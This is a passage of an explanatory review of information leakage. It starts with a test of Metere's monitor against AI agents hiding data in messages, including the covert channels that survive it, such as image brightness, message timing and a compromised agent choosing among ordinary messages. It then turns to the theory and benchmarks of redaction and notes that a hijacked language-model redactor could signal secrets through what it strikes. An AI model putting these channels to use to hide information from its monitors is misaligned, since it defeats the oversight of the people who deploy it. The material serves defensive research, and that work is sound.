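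To test the monitor, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images, sound or timing, each with a matching receiver. Metere then estimated the mutual information between the hidden bits and those the receiver recovered. The table shows how much of the hidden data the monitor destroyed in the text and timing tests.

| Where the data was hidden | Default settings | All protections on |
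|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, encoded blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Gaps between messages | Protection off | 100% |

By default, the monitor only logs the signals in the middle row, because blocking them could damage legitimate messages such as code or tables. It flagged every such attempt but let all the data through. With all protections on, fourteen of the fifteen methods had a measured leak of zero.

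The exception was the average brightness of an image. The monitor can't remove that signal without making a dark chart and a bright chart look alike, so it rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels. This still lets log₂ 8 = 3 bits escape per image. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always signal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The monitor's text checks don't cover interactive elements or the information attached to a message, such as its headers. Metere makes no general claim about data disguised as audible sound, and didn't measure an optional feature that has a language model reword each message.

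Metere calls the measured figures "residual capacity", but they measure only how much these receivers recovered. By the data-processing inequality, a receiver can recover at most the information in the delivered message, and it may recover less. Capacity is also a maximum over every way of using the channel, and the fifteen methods tested are a small sample. None of them hides data in the meaning of a message. Pandey and colleagues' compromised agent did something close to that by choosing among several ordinary messages, and standardising the spacing and synonyms might leave that choice intact.

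Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose product contains the monitor, and so has a commercial interest in the results. The paper presents both the defence and the attacks on it. Metere invites others to add hiding methods to the test, and attacks from outside the company would be better evidence of what the monitor misses.

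## What would it take to prove that a redacted text leaks nothing?

Redacting a text means removing or covering its secret parts so that the rest can go to people who aren't allowed to read the original. Researchers can prove that a redactor made no use of the secret words, but for any useful text they can't rule out that a reader could work out the secret, because some reader may already know the one fact needed to complete it. A proof is possible under a stated assumption about what readers know, but no public system provides one for ordinary prose.

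The US government is not waiting for such a proof. It plans to use AI to help redact documents that people request under the Freedom of Information Act (Dent, 2026, *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*).

### Two standards

Suppose someone at a chemical plant has reported a safety fault, and its managers want to publish the report without revealing who wrote it. Eight people could have written it, all equally likely. Call the writer's name S, the rest of the report P and the published text O.

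A redaction is *blind* if someone who had never seen the secret could have produced the same output. Formally, for any given P, the probability

Pr(O = o | P = p, S = s)

is the same for every name s. A clerk who receives the report with the name already cut out, and puts a standard box in the gap, meets this standard automatically.

A redaction is *independent* if the output leaves the odds on the secret unchanged:

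Pr(S = s | O = o) = Pr(S = s) for every s.

The clerk's redaction can fail this test because P may contain clues. If the report mentions that its writer was on the night shift, and only two of the eight people were, the uncertainty about the name falls from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The published text has then leaked 2 bits, even though the clerk never saw the name.

| Detail left in the report | People who fit | Bits leaked | Chance of guessing the writer |
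|---|---|---|---|
| None about the writer | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Worked the night shift | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Was the night-shift electrician | 1 | 3 | 100% |

To make the redaction independent, the plant also has to remove any mention of the shift and anything else that fits some of the eight better than others. That could include a turn of phrase, or a complaint about a machine that only a few of them use.

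Noninterference theorems for agents, such as the one for LLMbda, prove that changing data labelled secret does not affect public outputs. They don't cover the night shift, because it appears in a sentence labelled public. *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* makes a similar point about statistics, where protecting privacy is hard even if engineers have solved every problem of controlling where information flows.

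### Boxes that depend on the hidden words

In many published redactions, what remains visible still depends on the hidden text. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) examined 11 popular tools for redacting PDF files. Two left the words in the file underneath the black box, where a reader could copy them. The others removed the words but left traces of them in the page layout, because the size of a gap depends on the words removed. In a typical PDF made with Microsoft Word, the layout leaks about 13 bits of information about a hidden surname, enough to pick one out of about 8,000. Converting the page to an image reduces this leak but doesn't remove it.

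For a first name and surname drawn from a voter register, the uncertainty was 19.6 bits, and the layout could leak up to 15.9 of them. If the remaining 3.7 bits were spread evenly over the names, an attacker would guess correctly about 8 percent of the time. The actual success rate was 38 percent, because some names leave a much more distinctive gap than others.

Bland and colleagues searched millions of public documents from US courts, government inspectors and freedom-of-information releases. They found over 6,000 redactions that left the text in the file and over 300 where the layout could leak information about the hidden text. They notified the agencies and the makers of the redaction tools, and released software that repairs some of the faults.

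When the US Justice Department released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, it apparently made the simpler mistake of drawing black boxes over text instead of deleting it. Washington Examiner reporters recovered hidden text by copying and pasting it (*DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*). After a later release, lawyers complained that sloppy redactions had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. The department withdrew several thousand documents and blamed "technical or human error", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it’s taken down Epstein-related files* (2026).

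A redactor can avoid all of these faults by working without access to the secret, as the clerk does. The clues in the remaining text are harder to deal with, because whether a detail is a clue depends on the reader.

### What the reader already knows

A mention of the night shift in the redacted text reveals 2 bits to a reader who has seen the staff roster and nothing to a reader who hasn't. A proof that covered every reader would have to account for every fact any of them might know.

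In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) showed that this is impossible in general. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) illustrates the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that. Once the database publishes the Lithuanian average, they know her height, even if the database doesn't contain her record.

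The same thing can happen to a redacted report. Suppose a report hides whether Ana or Ben wrote it, but gives the month of an inspection, which readers knew only to be March or April. One reader has a note that reads "Ana if March, Ben if April". If the two months were equally likely, the note alone reveals nothing about the writer. The report alone may reveal nothing either, and could pass the independence test, but a reader with both can identify the writer.

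Dwork and Naor's proof generalises this trick. A useful release must teach readers something they couldn't have guessed. From that new information, the proof distils a string of nearly random bits as long as the secret, and uses the string as a key to encrypt the secret. The encrypted secret plays the part of the note. It is useless by itself, but anyone who also sees the release can rebuild the key and decrypt it. For a reader with this outside knowledge,

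Pr(learns the secret with the release) − Pr(learns it without) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is close to 1 if the secret was otherwise well hidden.

Dwork and Naor concede that such a reader is "arguably contrived", and they don't think the result is a reason to give up on limiting disclosure. But the result does mean that a proof has to specify which outside knowledge it covers. They call the obstacle "usefulness itself", since a blank page would be perfectly safe. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) restates the result for any release that contains non-trivial information. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out that the result still holds if all readers are assumed to start with the same known beliefs about the data.

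### What differential privacy offers instead

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, guarantees only a limit on how much adding a person's data to the database increases their risk. An attacker could still learn Terry Gross's height, but could have learned it almost as easily without her data.

The mechanism that produces the release must be random. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out the usual definition, in which two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A mechanism K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set Z of possible outputs,

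Pr(K(x) is in Z) ≤ e^ε × Pr(K(x′) is in Z).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Changing one person's data can make an output at most about 10 percent more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

To apply this to the safety report, treat any two versions of the report as neighbours if they differ only in who wrote it. The chance of guessing the writer is then at most

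e^ε / (e^ε + 7),

which is 13.6 percent at ε = 0.1, 28 percent at ε = 1 and 95.5 percent at ε = 5. Blind guessing gives 12.5 percent. The limit assumes that readers consider all eight people equally likely beforehand. A reader with other suspicions starts from different odds, but the release can still change the odds between any two suspects by a factor of at most e^ε.

The formula also shows why differential privacy suits statistics better than prose. An average is still usable after a little noise is added, but a sentence becomes false or garbled. For example, a truthful report can mention the night shift only if one of two people wrote it. The probability of that mention is zero for the other six, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. To satisfy it, the redactor would sometimes have to write "night shift" when the writer worked days, or leave the shift out altogether.

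Some researchers add noise one word at a time, by turning each word into a list of numbers, changing the numbers at random and converting the result back into a word. Gusain and Leith (2025), in *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, cite evidence that political views, medical conditions and gender can still be inferred, because the privacy guarantee covers each word separately and the clues are spread over the whole text. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) describes a related dispute about databases, in which one side argues that the privacy guarantee depends on assumptions about the data.

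### How much current redactors leave behind

Without a usable guarantee, researchers test redactors by trying to infer the removed information. For *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. They wrote 187 policies on what to keep secret and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from the texts. Eleven language models then redacted the texts, and another model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

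Each cell in the table gives the percentage of sensitive facts removed, followed by the percentage of other facts kept.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking out words | 38.9 / 80.2 | 41.8 / 75.8 | 44.6 / 78.3 |
| Rewriting once | 72.3 / 48.7 | 63.4 / 57.2 | 59.5 / 68.6 |
| Rewriting twice | 77.1 / 45.6 | 80.9 / 37.6 | 68.5 / 55.8 |

Striking out words removed between 36 and 52 percent of the sensitive facts across the models tested. The best result with any method was 80.9 percent, which still left almost a fifth of the sensitive facts in place and destroyed most of the harmless ones. More capable models have since been released and may do better.

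Redacting a conversation as it unfolds is harder for an agent than redacting a complete text. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano the texts in pieces, it removed 55.2 percent of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1 percent when it saw each text whole. A sentence that looks harmless can reveal a sensitive fact when combined with a later one, and by then the agent has already released it.

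Jeon and colleagues say that their benchmark gives no formal guarantee, and that formal methods often damage the fluency and coherence of free text. They argue that if a strong model can't infer a hidden fact, the practical risk is much lower. That is reasonable when the reader is a stranger, but a colleague who knows the roster may be able to infer a fact that the model couldn't.

Gusain and Leith try to apply differential privacy's measure, ε, to ordinary redaction. They train a small neural network to choose words whose removal makes a collection of sensitive sentences and a collection of harmless ones look alike. They estimate that ε falls close to zero after the network removes 20 to 30 percent of the words. An earlier method had to remove almost 80 percent.

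The paper presents this as an estimate and not a theoretical guarantee, because nobody can calculate the true value for realistic text. The estimate also compares numerical summaries of the sentences, which can't differ more than the sentences themselves, so the true ε may be higher. In the paper's example, the network removes "tone" and "ventral" from a medical phrase but leaves "organ failure" and "pallidum cell injury", from which a reader can still learn a good deal.

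Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, propose a test that doesn't need a list of clues. It uses a model that measures how far apart two texts are in meaning. Let x′ be the redacted text under test, y an unredacted text known to contain the secret, and y′ the redacted version of y. If x′ is closer in meaning to y than to y′, it probably retains something that the redactor took out of y. The text passes if, for every such y,

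D(x′, y) + δ > D(x′, y′),

where D is the distance and δ is the tolerance, ideally zero.

Bissias and colleagues proved that passing this test is enough for privacy under two conditions. Every clue to the secret must be related, by the model's measure, to what the redactor removes, and the comparison texts must cover every relevant case. Neither condition is certain to hold in practice, and they describe a pass as a diagnostic result, not an unconditional guarantee.

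The failures it finds are more informative. Bissias and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf tools, on their most inclusive settings, over 1,841 Enron emails that mentioned the company's chairman, Ken Lay. All four failed at zero tolerance. Three left his name in 225, 17 and 9 emails. The fourth removed every mention of his name but kept a sentence about someone who had sold "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy it.

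The test can also pass a redaction that leaks. In one set of photographs, a redactor had covered Leonardo DiCaprio's face and the test found no violation, although his name was legible on the wall behind him. In another experiment, the researchers hid the head and skin of an invented child in 100 pictures, and the test also found no violation. After they trained the distance model on pictures of the child, the test rejected the same redactions and passed the pictures only once the redactor had hidden the clothing too. As with the staff roster, the first redactions protected the child only from viewers who didn't know the child.

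### Answer-only disclosure

A partial proof is possible if the system controls exactly what leaves the user's computer. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, October 2026) describes ADLER, a system for people who want help from a powerful cloud model without giving it their private documents. A small model on the user's computer reads the document. The cloud model receives only a "public view" that the user has approved, such as the question alone or a redacted copy. The two models then write the answer together.

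Ordinary speculative decoding leaks private data when the small model can read that data and the large model runs in the cloud. This common technique speeds up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large one then accepts or replaces. Suppose a user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The small model, which has access to the bank statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model, which doesn't, rejects the draft and answers that it depends on the balance. The cloud company has still received the balance, because the draft was sent to its model for checking.

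ADLER reverses the roles. The cloud model proposes the next words, with probabilities for the likely alternatives, and the user's computer chooses each word. When its choice differs from the proposal, it sends back only the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there. Let X be the private document, V the public view, Y the finished answer, R the cloud's own random choices and T everything the cloud receives. Yuan and colleagues proved that

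I(X; T | V, R, Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Anyone with the public view, the answer and the cloud's replies could reconstruct every message without seeing the document. This is blindness for the messages, and it holds even if the cloud is malicious.

The answer itself can still contain the secret, so ADLER has a second safeguard. A ledger on the user's computer tracks how far the document has pulled the answer away from what the system would have written using the cloud's replies alone, and stops using the document when a budget runs out. The budget β is in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. If a secret has m equally likely values, the cloud's chance x of guessing it can't exceed the largest x for which

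x ln(mx) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x) / (1 − 1/m)] ≤ β.

Yuan and colleagues tested both safeguards by hiding a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asking for the code in 48 of them.

| Method | Code in the answer | Code sent to the cloud outside the answer | Proved limit on guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 | None |
| ADLER, 4 nats | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 34% |
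| ADLER, 16 nats | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 100% |
| ADLER, no budget limit | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 100% |

On its own, finding 0 leaks in 48 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6.1 percent. As a stronger check of the software, the researchers used only the public view, the answer and the cloud's replies to rebuild all 57,372 records of what the cloud had received.

The limit on guessing is much weaker than the theorem about messages. A six-digit code contains ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, so a budget of 16 nats allows the whole code to leak. The code stayed out of the answers at 16 nats in this test, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. Budgets also add up over several answers about the same document. At 4 nats per answer, the limit on the chance of guessing the code rises from 34 percent after one answer to about 63 percent after two, 89 percent after three and 100 percent after four. Limiting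 that chance to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves the answer almost no room to use the document.

Tight budgets greatly reduce usefulness on some tasks. On maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, a small model working alone got 41 percent right. ADLER raised this to 83 percent with no budget limit, but got only 2 percent right with a budget of 16 nats. A simpler method got 69 percent right without revealing anything beyond the public view. The cloud wrote a program for the problem with the numbers left blank, and the user's computer ran it offline on the real numbers.

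ADLER's proof covers the messages around a redacted text but not the quality of the redaction, because it takes the public view as given. If the user approves a badly redacted document, the cloud receives every clue left in it and the theorem still holds. The proof also excludes timing, which could leak information because the speed of the user's computer may depend on what it is reading.

### Requirements for a full proof

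A full proof needs labels on every clue to a secret as well as on the secret itself, so someone must mark the night shift as well as the name. For RedacBench, a language model drafted a list of the facts in each text, about 16 on average, and two experts checked it. That is a lot of work for an email, and it still doesn't prove that the list is complete. No public system produces complete labels for prose. A database with fixed columns comes closer to having them, because its owner can decide in advance which columns are secret.

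Hidden instructions in the document must not be able to steer the redactor. A hijacked language model could leave a secret in, or signal it through its choice of what to remove. If the model is free to keep or strike each of 20 harmless words, the pattern can carry 20 bits. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a redactor that gives a reason for everything it strikes out. This helps a human reviewer, but the redactor is a language model that reads the whole document. FLOWSEAL's release checker is also a language model. Bissias and colleagues leave redactors that try to beat their test for future work. Hidden instructions can't steer ordinary code that copies named fields, but such code can't redact free text.

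The output should contain only permitted fields, with nothing carried over from the original by default. Striking out passages starts with the full text, so any clue that nobody noticed stays in. The chemical plant could instead choose two fields, the type of fault and the year, before anyone reads the report, and publish only those. The result is blind as long as the values come from somewhere other than the secret, and independent if neither value points to any of the eight people more than the others. Guards that pass only data in a fixed form work on this principle, as does the message router that Pandey and colleagues tested. No public system does this for prose that readers would accept as a version of the original.

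The length of the output, the time of its release and the number of redactions must not vary with the secret. If a document can have between zero and seven boxes, the number of boxes can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to identify the writer of the safety report. A reader who sees a page with no boxes also learns that there was nothing to hide. Most of the PDF tools fail on length, and ADLER's theorem doesn't cover timing. Metere's monitor can space out an agent's messages but doesn't stop the agent from waiting longer. None of the public systems described here keeps all three independent of the secret.

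The system also has to keep track of earlier releases. Suppose one report reveals that the writer worked nights, which leaves Ana and Ben, and another reveals that the writer joined before 2020, which leaves Ana and three people on the day shift. Together the reports identify Ana. In the Epstein files, Associated Press reporters found names hidden in one document and exposed in another version of the same file, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. The German broadcaster DW found similar inconsistencies between audio files. ADLER partly meets this requirement, because its budgets add up across answers. But it tracks each document's budget separately and doesn't count the public views, so it would miss a secret that appears in two documents.

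Finally, the proof must state what it assumes about readers' knowledge. For example, ADLER's theorem about messages holds whatever the cloud company already believes about the document, while its limit on guessing assumes that every value of the secret is equally likely given the public view. Differential privacy allows for any outside knowledge, but only because it guarantees less. For a redacted report, it is hard to find an assumption that is true. The chemical plant could assume that readers haven't seen the staff roster, but the proof would then fail for anyone who has worked there.
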